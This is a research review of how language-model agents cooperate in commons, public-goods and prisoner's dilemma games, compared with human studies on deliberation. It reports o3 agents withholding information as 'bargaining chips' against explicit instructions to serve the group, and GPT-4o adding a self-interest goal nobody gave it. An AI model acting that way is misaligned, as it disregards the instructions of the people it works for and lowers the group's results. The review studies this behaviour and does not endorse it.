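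The four agents could have avoided this decline by closing a gap of 1.8 kWh. Each would have had to give up a little under half a kilowatt-hour a night, far less than the 3 kWh it could switch off. Part of the forecast was already in each round's prompt, which listed the reserve's level and expected inflow and included a warning that drawing the reserve down heavily would lower its future capacity "for everyone, including you". Each agent's goal was to keep its own power supply going for as long as the run lasted. The agents couldn't talk or see what the others had taken, and they didn't know that a run had 24 rounds.

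Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested three models, with ten runs in each condition. For each run, they measured the reserve gap, which is the average nightly shortfall below the reserve's half-full level, as a fraction of that level. The half-full level is 30 kWh, so a reserve that closes at 15 kWh every night has a gap of 0.5. The last column of the table gives the gap for a selfish benchmark, in which each agent calculates the best policy for itself with a discount factor γ of 0.90.

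| Demand on the reserve | Fastest regrowth | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 | Selfish benchmark, γ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.0 kWh | 13.75 kWh | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11.0 kWh | 11.0 kWh | 0 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| 11.0 kWh | 10.0 kWh | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 | 0.356 |
| 11.0 kWh | 9.17 kWh | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 | 0.582 |
| 16.2 kWh | 13.5 kWh | 0.630 | 0.630 | 0.717 | 0.193 |

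All three models sustained the reserve as long as it could regrow what they needed, and overused it as soon as it couldn't. When the reserve could regrow at most 9.17 kWh, the agents nearly emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. This hurt the agents themselves, who had to buy more than 93% of their grid power in the second half of the run.

The selfish benchmark also shows that self-interest didn't make this inevitable. With γ at 0.95, selfish agents would have kept the reserve at or above half full in every condition. So would a social planner, a single decision-maker who picks one policy for all four agents to maximize the group's total. In the main scarcity conditions, the models' results fell within the range for selfish agents with γ between about 0.90 and 0.92. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues therefore describe the groups as behaving like "impatient optimisers". They add that this label describes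 the path of the reserve and doesn't measure anything inside the models. Limited planning, a partial understanding of regrowth or a failure to coordinate could each produce the same path.

Not knowing how long the run would last might also produce it. If γ is read as the chance of another round, a value of 0.91 corresponds to an expected run of about eleven rounds. An agent that guessed this length would have been wrong, but nothing in the prompt ruled it out.

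Neither impatience nor a short expected run explains the last row of the table well. In that condition, the experimenters sped up regrowth and raised demand in proportion. Selfish agents would have had a gap of only 0.193 with γ at 0.90 and 0.045 with γ at 0.91, but the models' gaps were above 0.6. The models would have to be much more impatient in this condition than in the others, for no obvious reason.

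A simpler rule may fit better, in which each agent works out that night's shortage and requests that amount from the reserve. This rule is ruinous only when demand exceeds regrowth, which matches the pattern in the table. In the harshest of the four main conditions, demand was 1.2 times the fastest regrowth, and requests over the first twelve rounds averaged 1.21 times the fastest regrowth. Model averages ranged from 1.04 for GPT-5.4-mini to 1.48 for Gemini, so no single rule describes all three models. But if many agents did something like this, their good results under abundance aren't evidence of foresight, because they never had to hold back.

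Higher reasoning effort didn't reliably fix the problem when Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues repeated the same condition with it. Gemini's gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102, but GPT-5.4-mini's went from 0.394 to 0.463 and Grok's from 0.576 to 0.581, and neither of those two changes was statistically significant. The reserve still fell below half full for all three models. Gemini's improvement suggests that too little reasoning was part of its problem, but the other two must have needed something else.

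### Forecasting the other agents

Even an agent that understands regrowth perfectly needs to know what the others will take. *Theory of Scene* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that prompting agents to predict those choices helps. In GovSim runs without communication, agents that predicted the others' choices and then chose their best response had a total gain of 207, compared with 400 for agents that worked out from the situation how the group should divide the resource.

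Forecasting can fail because all the agents run on the same model and reason alike. Suppose each of the five fishermen predicts that the other four will take 8 tons each. Each then takes the 18 tons left under the sustainable limit of 50, and together they take 90. Every agent's prediction is wrong because the others made the same prediction and acted on it. In a simpler game from the same paper, agents predicted each other's choices with more than 90% accuracy when they all had to pick the same target. When they had to divide the targets among themselves, accuracy fell to about 30%.

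The more successful agents first checked whether what one agent takes is lost to the rest, as it is with fish. If so, they divided the resource into shares, which didn't require predicting what other agents would do. On a full lake, agents that reason alike can each arrive at 10 tons this way without communicating.

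## Longer deliberation in language models

In the fishery, reasoning models did better than ordinary models of similar size. But in public goods games, longer thinking led most of the models tested in 2024 and 2025 to give less.

### GPT-4o with added steps

Li and Shirado told GPT-4o that it was in a group of four, each starting with 100 points. Each player either contributes all 100 to a project, which doubles the points and splits them evenly among the four, or keeps them. If all four contribute, each ends with 200 points. If nobody does, each ends with 100. A player who keeps its points while the other three contribute ends with 250. The researchers gave the model no goal and told it that everything else, "such as preferable strategies, trust level, and future interaction, is uncertain".

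GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it decided straight away. Li and Shirado also made it write a fixed number of reasoning steps before deciding. Cooperation fell by about 60% with five or six steps, and with 15 steps it was 33%. Most of the drop therefore came with the first five or six steps.

Asking GPT-4o to reflect on its first answer cut cooperation by 57.7%, to roughly 40%. The prompt was "Reflect on your previous response. Consider the outcomes and respond again."

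These results could mean that thinking makes a model more selfish, so that it gives less weight to the other players' points. They could also mean that thinking makes the model better at following the incentives it is shown, in which case it would contribute more if the payoffs or its instructions favored contributing. Both explanations predict lower contributions in this game, because a player that contributes 100 points gets only 50 back.

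One of GPT-4o's reasoning chains shows why it is hard to tell the two apart. Its five steps were to clarify the objective, analyze the consequences of cooperating, analyze the consequences of defecting, compare the outcomes, and "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". Nobody had asked GPT-4o to look after its own interest. Once it had adopted that goal, simple arithmetic would lead it to keep the points, so the last step could explain the whole drop in any trial where it appeared. A single example doesn't show how often the step appeared.

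The prompt did not specify a goal, so GPT-4o supplied one in a step it wrote itself. That step is part of the model's deliberation rather than a flaw in the experiment, but it limits the conclusions the experiment can support.

The reflection test didn't mention self-interest, and cooperation still fell by more than half. But asking a model to answer again can suggest that its first answer was wrong, and a model that has just chosen to contribute can only change its answer by keeping the points. If GPT-4o had picked at random the second time, it would have contributed in half the trials, which is close to the result. Random switching is a less plausible explanation for the 33% after 15 steps.

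Keeping the points isn't clearly the best selfish choice either, because the prompt doesn't rule out further rounds. If the other three would stop contributing for good once someone free-rides, a player who keeps its points gains 50 now and loses 100 in every later round. By the same calculation as for the seven-player pot, a player then does at least as well by contributing when γ is 1/3 or more. So a selfish player that thought another round fairly likely could have good reason to start by contributing. Li and Shirado also note that starting with defection can lead to worse outcomes. When GPT-4o kept its points, it may have been solving a simpler, one-round version of the problem in the prompt.

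### The same games with reasoning models

Li and Shirado next compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same five families, again with 100 trials each. They also used two simpler games. In their prisoner's dilemma, each of two players can give its 100 points to the other, who receives double. In the dictator game, the model has 100 points, its partner has none, and the model decides how many to give. Each table cell lists the ordinary model's result first and the reasoning model's second.

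| Models | Public goods: trials in which it contributed | Prisoner's dilemma: trials in which it gave | Dictator game: average points given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 96, 20 | 95, 16 | 50, 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 100, 2 | 96, 3 | 47, 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 23, 0 | 3, 0 | 49, 28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 99, 93 | 100, 96 | 41, 32 |
| Qwen3-30B, with extended thinking | 64, 0 | 100, 0 | 50, 10 |

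The reasoning model gave less in all fifteen comparisons, but how much less varied widely. GPT-4o and o1 differ in their training as well as in how long they think, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of thinking. The Claude and Qwen comparisons isolate it better, because Li and Shirado used the same model with extended thinking switched on or off. With thinking on, Claude made 6 fewer contributions out of 100, and Qwen went from 64 to none. How much a model gives after thinking must therefore depend heavily on how its developer trained it.

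The dictator game is the best evidence here that thinking makes models more selfish. Giving fell in all five families when models thought first. If thinking only helped models understand their incentives, giving should not have changed, because it is already obvious in this game that a model loses every point it hands over. The change was partial, though. A completely selfish model would hand over nothing, and o1 did so in only 16% of trials.

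Li and Shirado also tested whether models would give up points to punish others. In one game, the model watches one player take points from another and can then spend 6 of its own points to remove 30 from the taker. A selfish model would keep its 6 points. GPT-4o punished in 98 of 100 trials and o1 in only 59, which is consistent with the view that reasoning models act selfishly. DeepSeek-R1's results are not consistent with that view. It never cooperated in the public goods game or the prisoner's dilemma, but it punished the taker in all 100 trials. Claude with extended thinking also punished every time.

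R1 may have behaved this way because it recognized the games. The prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game are standard textbook problems, and the textbook solution for a selfish player is to defect. A model trained to find correct answers may give that solution even if it doesn't generally act selfishly. Li and Shirado suggest that reasoning models may also try to beat others in games where everyone can gain because developers train and test them largely on tasks that resemble contests. Neither explanation has direct evidence yet.

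### A choice between two groups

Piedrahita and colleagues gave their agents a way to enforce contributions. Seven agents running on the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose a group with sanctions or one without, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. Members of the sanctioning group then received 20 more tokens each, saw what the others had contributed, and could spend tokens to reward or punish them. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took away three. Members kept whatever they didn't spend. If all seven joined this group and spent nothing on rewards or punishment, each earned 52 tokens in a round when everyone contributed in full and 40 when nobody contributed.

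Punishment can give even a selfish agent a reason to contribute. In a group of seven, an agent that holds back three tokens gains about 2.3, so a single punishment token more than cancels the gain. But the punisher has to spend its own tokens, so a selfish agent would rather leave punishing to someone else.

The agents couldn't talk to each other. They saw their own last five rounds and what everyone had contributed and earned, but the program reshuffled the agents' labels every round, so no agent could reward or retaliate against a particular partner for past behavior. The table shows averages over five runs per model, except for o1-preview and o3-mini on its high setting, which had one run each. A free-riding decision is a contribution of 5 tokens or fewer.

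| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the sanctioning group | Free-riding decisions | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 41.5 |
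| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 39.8 |

Each of the four ordinary models contributed more than any reasoning model. Piedrahita and colleagues sorted the groups into four patterns by how contributions changed over the rounds. The ordinary models became increasingly cooperative. o1-mini agents left the sanctioning group, and their contributions eventually fell to zero. o3-mini agents on low and medium effort kept contributing about 10 tokens per round. o1-preview and o3-mini on high effort swung between cooperating and defecting.

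Average contributions by o3-mini agents rose with each increase in reasoning effort, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens, which doesn't fit the idea that more thinking means less giving, though the last figure comes from a single run. At high effort, the agents contributed at least 15 tokens about two-thirds of the time and free-rode most of the rest. They also earned the least of any group, less than the 40 tokens each would have had if nobody had contributed. Punishment probably explains the low earnings, since each punishment token costs the group four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target.

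The models generally rewarded other agents more often than they punished them. Human players in the experiment that Piedrahita and colleagues adapted punished 1.66 times for every reward, while the models punished between 0 and 0.88 times. Rewards only move tokens from one agent to another, so they don't reduce the group's total. GPT-4o's groups hardly ever punished and earned the most, even though three of the other models contributed more on average.

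The ordinary models in this experiment also reasoned before acting. Every agent had to explain its decisions, and the prompt for choosing a group included the instruction to "reason deeply about the best strategy". GPT-4o still contributed 13.7 tokens on average and never free-rode, although a few reasoning steps had been enough to make it defect in most of Li and Shirado's trials. The difference may be due to the prospect of rewards and punishments, or to seeing the others contribute in earlier rounds.

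### What the agents wrote about their choices

Piedrahita and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the reasons agents gave for their contributions. Increasingly cooperative agents made arguments about individual earnings in 86% of decisions, about as often as increasingly defecting agents (92%). But the cooperative agents argued for encouraging cooperation in 92% of decisions, compared with 28% for the defecting agents. The defecting agents appealed to Nash equilibrium in 36% of decisions and to free-riding in 28%, while the cooperative agents rarely did either.

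In one example, a Llama agent justified contributing all 20 tokens because this would "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". In a group of seven, however, an agent gets back only 0.23 of each token it contributes, so the contribution itself lowers its payoff. Contributing everything could still raise the agent's payoff if it brought rewards or led others to contribute more, and the agent did go on to mention rewards. An o1-mini agent in the group without sanctions wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff", which is correct for a single round. Both agents appealed to their own earnings, but o1-mini did the arithmetic better. This supports the incentive reading, since part of the ordinary models' generosity may have come from misunderstanding the game.

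Llama may also cooperate largely by default. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), the same model played a public goods game without being asked to reason and cooperated at least 99.5% of the time, whether it saw none of the earlier rounds or 80 of them. Piedrahita and colleagues changed the multiplier, the starting tokens and the strength of punishment, with one run for each change, and Llama's agents contributed at least 85% of their tokens in every run.

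o1-mini responded to such changes, but not as a careful calculator would. When the multiplier rose from 1.6 to 2.5, giving became cheaper for the agent and more useful to the group, yet its average contribution fell from 5.4 tokens to 1.4. (In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), by contrast, cooperation rose with the multiplier in all three models tested.) When Piedrahita and colleagues described the game as a community project without changing any payoffs, o1-mini's free-riding dropped from 69% of decisions to 46%. An agent that followed only the payoffs would have ignored the new wording. With single runs, some of these differences may be noise.

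A model's written reasoning is also imperfect evidence of what drove its choice. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) describes a model that treated one kind of partner noticeably differently, but its chain of thought did not clearly mention the relevant fact about that partner. How an agent's behavior changes with the payoffs is therefore better evidence of what drives its choices than its written reasoning.

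### A game in which cooperation pays

De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, tested whether models respond to payoffs that favor cooperation. Their main game was a 20-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players get 5 points if they both cooperate and 3 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 7 and the cooperator gets 2. They compared this with a harmony game, in which a player always earns more by cooperating. Cooperating earns 8 points instead of 7 if the partner cooperates, and 7 instead of 3 if the partner defects.

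The partners followed scripts, some generous and some exploitative, and the experimenters also varied the partner's reputation and facial expression. None of this should matter in the harmony game, because cooperating is best against any partner.

Three ordinary models from 2024 and early 2025 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) cooperated in the harmony game only about 60% of the time and tended to copy their partner's moves. Claude 3.5 once defected to make sure of "at least 7 points", although it would have received only 3 if its partner had also defected. Three newer reasoning models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2) cooperated in every round with every type of partner.

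A selfish model would also cooperate in the harmony game, so this result doesn't distinguish the selfish reading from the incentive reading. It does show that reasoning training hasn't made these three models competitive regardless of the payoffs. It also shows that a better grasp of the payoffs can increase cooperation, because the older models often defected even when doing so lowered their own payoffs.

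The final round of the prisoner's dilemma is more revealing because the models knew it was the last. Defecting against a partner who cooperated would earn 7 points instead of 5, with no risk of retaliation. Against generous partners, GPT-5.2 always defected in that round and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated if the partner had a good reputation and did so less reliably otherwise. All three had read the harmony game's payoffs perfectly, so Claude probably didn't pass up the extra 2 points because it misunderstood the payoffs. It seems that a model can recognize a selfish incentive without acting on it.

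In the prisoner's dilemma overall, the reasoning models cooperated 52% to 57% of the time, about as often as the older models (43% to 57%). They cooperated in 91% of rounds with generous partners but only 18% with exploitative ones, which is evidence against a general loss of cooperation.

De Melo and colleagues warn that their two sets of models differ in training data, size and safety training as well as in reasoning. In the main runs, they also asked only the newer models to explain every decision. With thinking set to the minimum, the newer models still cooperated in every round of the harmony game except one, in which Claude defected. The improvement therefore probably comes mostly from training, not from longer thinking before each choice. But reasoning training isn't enough by itself, since none of the six open-weight models they tested, including two "thinking" versions, cooperated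 fully in that game.

### When helping costs nothing

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, removed the reason a selfish agent has for not giving in the public goods game. Ten agents running on the same model work for 20 rounds on tasks that each require four pieces of information. The pieces are spread among the agents, who can see who holds what. Sending a piece is free, and the sender keeps a copy. An agent earns money only from its own tasks, but all ten are instructed to cooperate and maximize the total. The best plan is simple: request every missing piece, send whatever others request, and submit tasks as soon as they are complete.

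Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many tasks as a program following this plan, and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 65% as many. OpenAI's o3 completed only 17% as many, while the smaller o3-mini completed 50%.

To find out why, Yadav and colleagues used a program to automate one half of the exchange at a time. When the program answered every request, o3 reached 95%, so it could plan and complete the tasks. When the program made the requests and the model only had to answer them, o3 reached 15%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 99%. The agents' private notes are consistent with o3 holding back on purpose. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", and 39% of its notes mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage. The share was zero for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

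This is some of the strongest evidence that a reasoning model can put its own interests first. The agents were instructed to serve the group and lost nothing by sharing, but o3 still bargained. Bargaining also served o3's own interests poorly, since an o3 agent completed between three and four tasks on average, while ten agents that helped each other would have completed about 20 each. o3 behaved as if it were in a market, where giving something away is a mistake, but this game had no prices and no shortage of copies.

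The test that automated requests may exaggerate how unwilling some models were to share. In the normal version, o3-mini answered about 95% of requests truthfully, yet its score fell from 50% to 17% in the automated test. It may have been unable to handle the number of automatic requests, rather than unwilling to share. The evidence that o3 was unwilling is stronger, because it answered only 60% of requests in the normal version and its notes often mention withholding.

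When Yadav and colleagues offered agents $1,000 for each piece they shared, a tenth of what a task earned, o3's output nearly tripled. Explaining the best plan without offering payment raised it by 83%. A selfish agent would respond to the payment, but the plan should have little effect on it, so o3's low output was probably due partly to confusion about what to do.

Some reasoning models did well here, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the eight models tested. DeepSeek-R1, which had never contributed in Li and Shirado's games, reached 71% when it only had to answer requests. GPT-4.1-mini, which isn't a reasoning model, had the lowest overall score at 6%, largely because it struggled to complete tasks even when the others helped automatically.

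### Roles that outweigh payoffs

If thinking mainly makes models follow incentives, showing them the payoffs should change what they do. Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, tested this with four small non-reasoning models, prompted to reason step by step. Four agents act as an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen, and each chooses between two actions, such as polluting or producing cleanly. In 12 of the 53 scenarios, the payoffs lead to a "tragedy" in which everyone picks the harmful option. In the other 41, the environmentally friendly outcome is the Nash equilibrium. Some agents received a description of their character's motives, and others received only the role. Some saw a full table of payoffs, while others had to infer the incentives from a story.

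Agents given character descriptions almost never ended up in the tragedy, even when they were shown the payoff table. With the table but no descriptions, Qwen2.5-7B reached it in 65% of runs and Qwen2.5-32B in 90%. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B never reached it under any conditions. Step-by-step reasoning alone therefore didn't make these models play selfishly. Only the Qwen models acted on the selfish incentive, and only when they had the payoff table and no character description.

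The other 41 scenarios are harder to explain by incentives. In these, the payoffs supported the environmentally friendly outcome, so showing them should have helped or at least done no harm. Instead, when the agents had no character descriptions, adding the payoff table cut Qwen2.5-32B's success from 96% of runs to 17%. A run succeeds only if all four agents choose correctly, so agents that each did so independently 64% of the time would succeed as a group in about 17% of runs. Even so, an agent that understood the table should have done much better than 64%. The table listed four payoffs for each of 16 outcomes, and the models may have lost track of them, or the numbers may have prompted them to play competitively.

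Manoranjan and Gaikwad used models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, so larger reasoning models may well cope better with the table. But their results suggest that the role given to the model is a further difference between the experiments in which reasoning models looked selfish and those in which they did not. Li and Shirado addressed the model as an anonymous participant in a game with points, while GovSim gives it a name, a trade and four colleagues. Such a role may keep a model from giving the textbook answer, however long it reasons.

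### Differences between developers

The widest comparison of recent models suggests that cooperation depends more on who trained a model than on whether it reasons. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The developer explained more of this variation than model size, generation or reasoning ability did. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time and its thinking version 26.5%, a much smaller gap than Li and Shirado had found between Gemini 2.0 Flash and its thinking version.

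Newer models weren't consistently more or less cooperative than older ones. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, though it was 48.4% for the larger GPT-5.4. Among Google's models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, which suggests that thinking doesn't always make models more selfish.

GPT-5 Nano defected constantly, even though this scores poorly against an opponent that retaliates. Each game had ten rounds, in which two cooperators got 3 points each per round, two defectors got 1 each, and a lone defector got 5. One of the scripted opponents played tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Against this opponent, a model that always defects earns 14 points, while a model that cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth earns 32. Gemini 3 Pro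 came closer to the second strategy, usually cooperating until round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten, when cooperating could no longer benefit it. Maximizing its own score therefore explains Gemini 3 Pro's play fairly well, but GPT-5 Nano cooperated too little to fit that explanation and Claude Opus 4.6 too much.

A more direct test would have one model play one public goods game with thinking switched on and off. The experimenter would tell half the agents to maximize their own points and half to maximize the group's total. If thinking makes models follow their incentives, it should lower contributions under the first goal and raise them under the second. If it makes them selfish, it should lower contributions under both. Yadav and colleagues set a group goal but didn't vary thinking, while Li and Shirado varied thinking but set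 no goal.

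## Deliberation and cooperation in people

*Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (Rand, Greene and Nowak, 2012) reported that people contribute less after deliberating, but later experiments have found a much smaller effect, and there may be none at all. Even so, when a language model contributes less after reasoning, a common response is that people do the same. Li and Shirado based their paper's title on that of the 2012 study and describe their results as a parallel to it.

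### Habits from everyday life

The psychologist David Rand and his colleagues explain their result with the social heuristics hypothesis. In everyday life, people mostly deal with others they will meet again, who can return a favor or damage their reputation. Cooperating usually benefits them in the long run, so it becomes a habit. They carry the habit into laboratory games, even when they play a single round with strangers. If they stop to think, they notice that nobody can repay or punish them in this game, and they move towards the selfish choice.

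The seven-player pot shows how such a habit could arise, since contributing can leave a player better off if the game continues but never in a single round. Capraro's (2019) *The dual-process approach to human sociality* generalizes this to any one-shot game. It proposes that people who decide intuitively play a Nash equilibrium of the game's real-life counterpart, which may be repeated, while people who deliberate play a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game itself.

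The hypothesis therefore predicts that deliberation will leave cooperation unchanged or increase it where cooperating benefits people in the long run. Experience should also affect how people respond to time pressure, because those who have often played laboratory games have had a chance to learn that selfishness earns more in them. Cone and Rand (2014), in *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas*, cite evidence that such experience weakens the effect of time pressure. In their own experiment, time pressure raised contributions when they presented the game as a competition, but not when they used the standard cooperative wording.

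### Ten seconds to decide

Rand, Greene and Nowak found that people who decided faster contributed more. But speed alone is weak evidence of intuition, because people with strong preferences tend to decide quickly whatever those preferences are. *Cooperation, Response Time, and Social Value Orientation*, a meta-analysis covering 5,232 people, found that highly prosocial people were quick to cooperate and highly individualist people were quick to defect.

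Rand and colleagues therefore also controlled decision time. In the four-player game that Li and Shirado later copied, they told some players to decide within ten seconds and others to wait at least that long. In the version that other laboratories later repeated, the hurried players contributed 15.3 percentage points more of their money than the players told to wait, counting only those who kept to the time limits. The difference was 8.6 points when everyone was counted.

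In 2017, Bouwmeester and colleagues published a replication in which 21 laboratories followed the same preregistered plan. Hurried players contributed 0.37 points less than players who had to wait. Among only the players who kept to the time limits, the hurried ones contributed 10.37 points more. The estimates differ so much because 65.9% of the hurried players missed the deadline, while only 7.5% of those told to wait answered too early.

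Excluding people in the hurried group who took longer than ten seconds leaves the fastest third of that group to be compared with nearly all of the other. Suppose time pressure has no effect, but people who naturally decide within ten seconds contribute 16 points more than slower people. Excluding the slower 65.9% would then raise the hurried group's average by about 10.5 points, close to what the laboratories found. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but excluding people for how they behaved afterwards can make the groups differ again.

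Rand has argued that including everyone hides the effect, because many players in the time-pressure group missed the deadline. Including them would shrink the measured effect but not remove it. If time pressure had raised contributions by 10.37 points among the third who met the deadline and had no effect on the rest, the whole time-pressure group should still have contributed about 3.5 points more.

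The time limit may not have isolated intuition. Capraro points out that players could spend as long as they liked on the instructions before the clock started, so they may already have thought the decision through. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* put a much tighter limit on the instruction screen, and cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma fell. However, people who rush through the rules may not understand them. *Cooperation in Public Good Games* (Goeschl and Lohse, 2018) warns that time pressure can cause confusion, which an experimenter could mistake for intuition.

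*Is intuition really cooperative?* describes an experiment designed to avoid both missed deadlines and misunderstanding. The experiment found more cooperation under time pressure, which its authors call the first evidence of this effect from researchers unconnected with Rand's group. None of the 12 earlier independent studies they counted had found a positive effect.

### The pooled evidence

Researchers have tried to suppress deliberation by having people memorize digits while they decide, giving them a tiring self-control task beforehand, or telling them to trust their feelings. Rand's 2016 meta-analysis, *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, combined 67 studies with 17,647 participants in total. When cooperating didn't serve a player's own interest, people encouraged to rely on intuition cooperated 17.3% more than those encouraged to deliberate, a difference of about 6 percentage points. When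 cooperating could benefit the player later, there was no significant difference.

Critics of the hypothesis then pooled 82 experiments on one-shot games, and *Intuition, Deliberation, and Cooperation* (Rand, 2019) pooled 91. Both analyses included people who hadn't followed the instructions.

| Meta-analysis | Experiments included | Extra cooperation under intuition (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
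| Critics | All 82 | 2.2 |
| Critics | Without emotion prompts | 1.0 (p = 0.076) |
| Rand | All 91 | 3.1 |
| Rand | Without emotion prompts | 1.6 (p = 0.009) |

The emotion prompts told people to rely on emotion instead of reason. They had much larger effects than the other methods, about 15 points more than time pressure in the critics' analysis. People may simply infer from such a prompt that the experimenter expects generosity. When these experiments are excluded, the two sides disagree about whether the effect is 1.0 or 1.6 points and whether it differs from zero. Either figure is a small fraction of the 2012 result. The critics calculate that a single experiment would need more than 50,000 participants to detect a one-point effect reliably.

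The evidence that intuition affects giving is even weaker. *Altruism, fast and slow?* combines 22 studies with more than 12,000 participants and reports an overall effect of promoting intuition very close to zero. This weakens the parallel with language models, because the best evidence that thinking makes models selfish came from the dictator game, a standard test of altruism.

Research on children doesn't fit the hypothesis well either. *Stable intuition and the rise of deliberative prosociality in childhood* covers ages 3 to 10 and finds that deliberate choices become more prosocial with age while intuitive ones stay stable. If intuitive cooperation comes from experience, one might expect it to grow over those years, although children may form the habit before age three.

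In a 2023 revision of his review, Capraro concludes that intuition favors self-preservation. People avoid being harmed, avoid harming others (especially when they could be harmed themselves), and dislike getting less than others. On this view, an intuitive choice could be generous in one game and selfish in another.

### When the resource grows back

Most of these experiments used games with no resource to deplete. Brozyna, Guilfoos and Atlas (2018), in *Slow and deliberate cooperation in the commons*, tested how time pressure affects people sharing a renewable resource, which they believed no earlier study had done. Players under time pressure took more and destroyed the resource sooner.

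The 120 students played in groups of four and didn't know how many rounds there would be. Each round, a player could take up to 60 tokens, in any combination, from a private account that never ran out and a shared account whose tokens were worth twice as much. The shared account started at its maximum of 360 tokens. After each round, it regained a quarter of the gap between its balance and 360, but if the balance fell below 30, it stopped growing. In half the sessions, players had only seven seconds per round.

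This account grows fastest when it is nearly empty, unlike GovSim's lake. The best plan for the group is to take a lot early on and then leave exactly 30 tokens each round. Those 30 tokens grow back by 82.5, so each player can take about 20.6 every round. A player who also grabs the last 30 tokens gains them once and loses 20.6 in every later round. If the other three stick to their shares, restraint pays when

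20.6γ/(1 − γ) ≥ 30,

so when γ is at least about 0.59. Even a moderately patient selfish player would therefore have reason to protect the account. But, as on the lake, the best response to others who are going to empty it is to take as much as possible.

Brozyna and colleagues took the game from Kimbrough and Vostroknutov, who model it in *The Social and Ecological Determinants of Common Pool Resource Sustainability*. The dilemma disappears in the model if the resource grows back fast enough, because selfish players then preserve it in equilibrium. With four players and these limits, that would happen if the account regained more than about 27% of the gap each round. Brozyna and colleagues set the rate at 25%, just low enough that rushing to empty the account is still an equilibrium.

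The seven-second limit roughly doubled the rate at which shared accounts collapsed. Players who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test, three questions that each have a tempting wrong answer, were in groups whose accounts collapsed less often. Both results suggest thinking helped players preserve the resource.

As in the one-shot studies, missed deadlines complicate the results. A player who ran out of time took nothing that round, which left more tokens in the account. Brozyna and colleagues therefore excluded 16 of the 90 groups from the collapse analysis, probably about a third of the groups under time pressure. This was reasonable because a missed deadline isn't a decision to hold back, but the remaining groups may have differed from the excluded ones in other ways. In the analysis of how much people took, including those who missed the deadline weakened the effect. The main collapse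 analysis also treated players as individuals, even though all four members of a group share the same collapse, so it may overstate how certain the result is.

It's also unclear what the hurried players got wrong. Their harvests varied no more from round to round than other players' did, which is evidence against random mistakes. They may have consistently misjudged regrowth, or understood it but expected the others to overharvest. Rauwolf, McKinnon and colleagues point out that in group games it's hard to tell whether players depleted a resource because they misunderstood it or for social reasons.

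Brozyna and colleagues consider their result consistent with the social heuristics hypothesis, because cooperation in this game can benefit players in the long run. But the result is only a weak test of the hypothesis, which was compatible with either no effect or a benefit from deliberation. If people had a general habit of cooperating, they should also have protected the account when they were in a hurry. Explaining why they didn't requires the added assumption that people's intuitions are short-sighted when a resource changes over time.

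### Ability and foresight in the commons

Baggio, Freeman and colleagues (2019), in *The importance of cognitive diversity for sustaining the commons*, studied whether groups with greater ability manage a shared resource better. Groups of four players collected tokens that grew back on a computer grid, in six three-minute rounds. They could communicate before each round. After the third round, the experimenters halved or doubled the regrowth rate without telling the players.

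Baggio and colleagues estimated each group's general intelligence from its members' average college admission test score. They measured theory of mind, the ability to reason about other people's intentions, with questions about a short story. They used the lowest theory of mind score in each group because they expected that one member who misread the others could cause conflict.

When regrowth fell, groups that scored high on both general intelligence and theory of mind were less likely to exhaust the tokens and collected more of what was available. Groups with high general intelligence but low theory of mind put more pressure on the resource and tended to exhaust it sooner. When regrowth improved, general intelligence was enough to do well. The researchers measured these abilities rather than changing them, so something else about the groups could explain the differences. But the results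 fit the two problems an agent faces on the lake, forecasting the stock and anticipating the other users.

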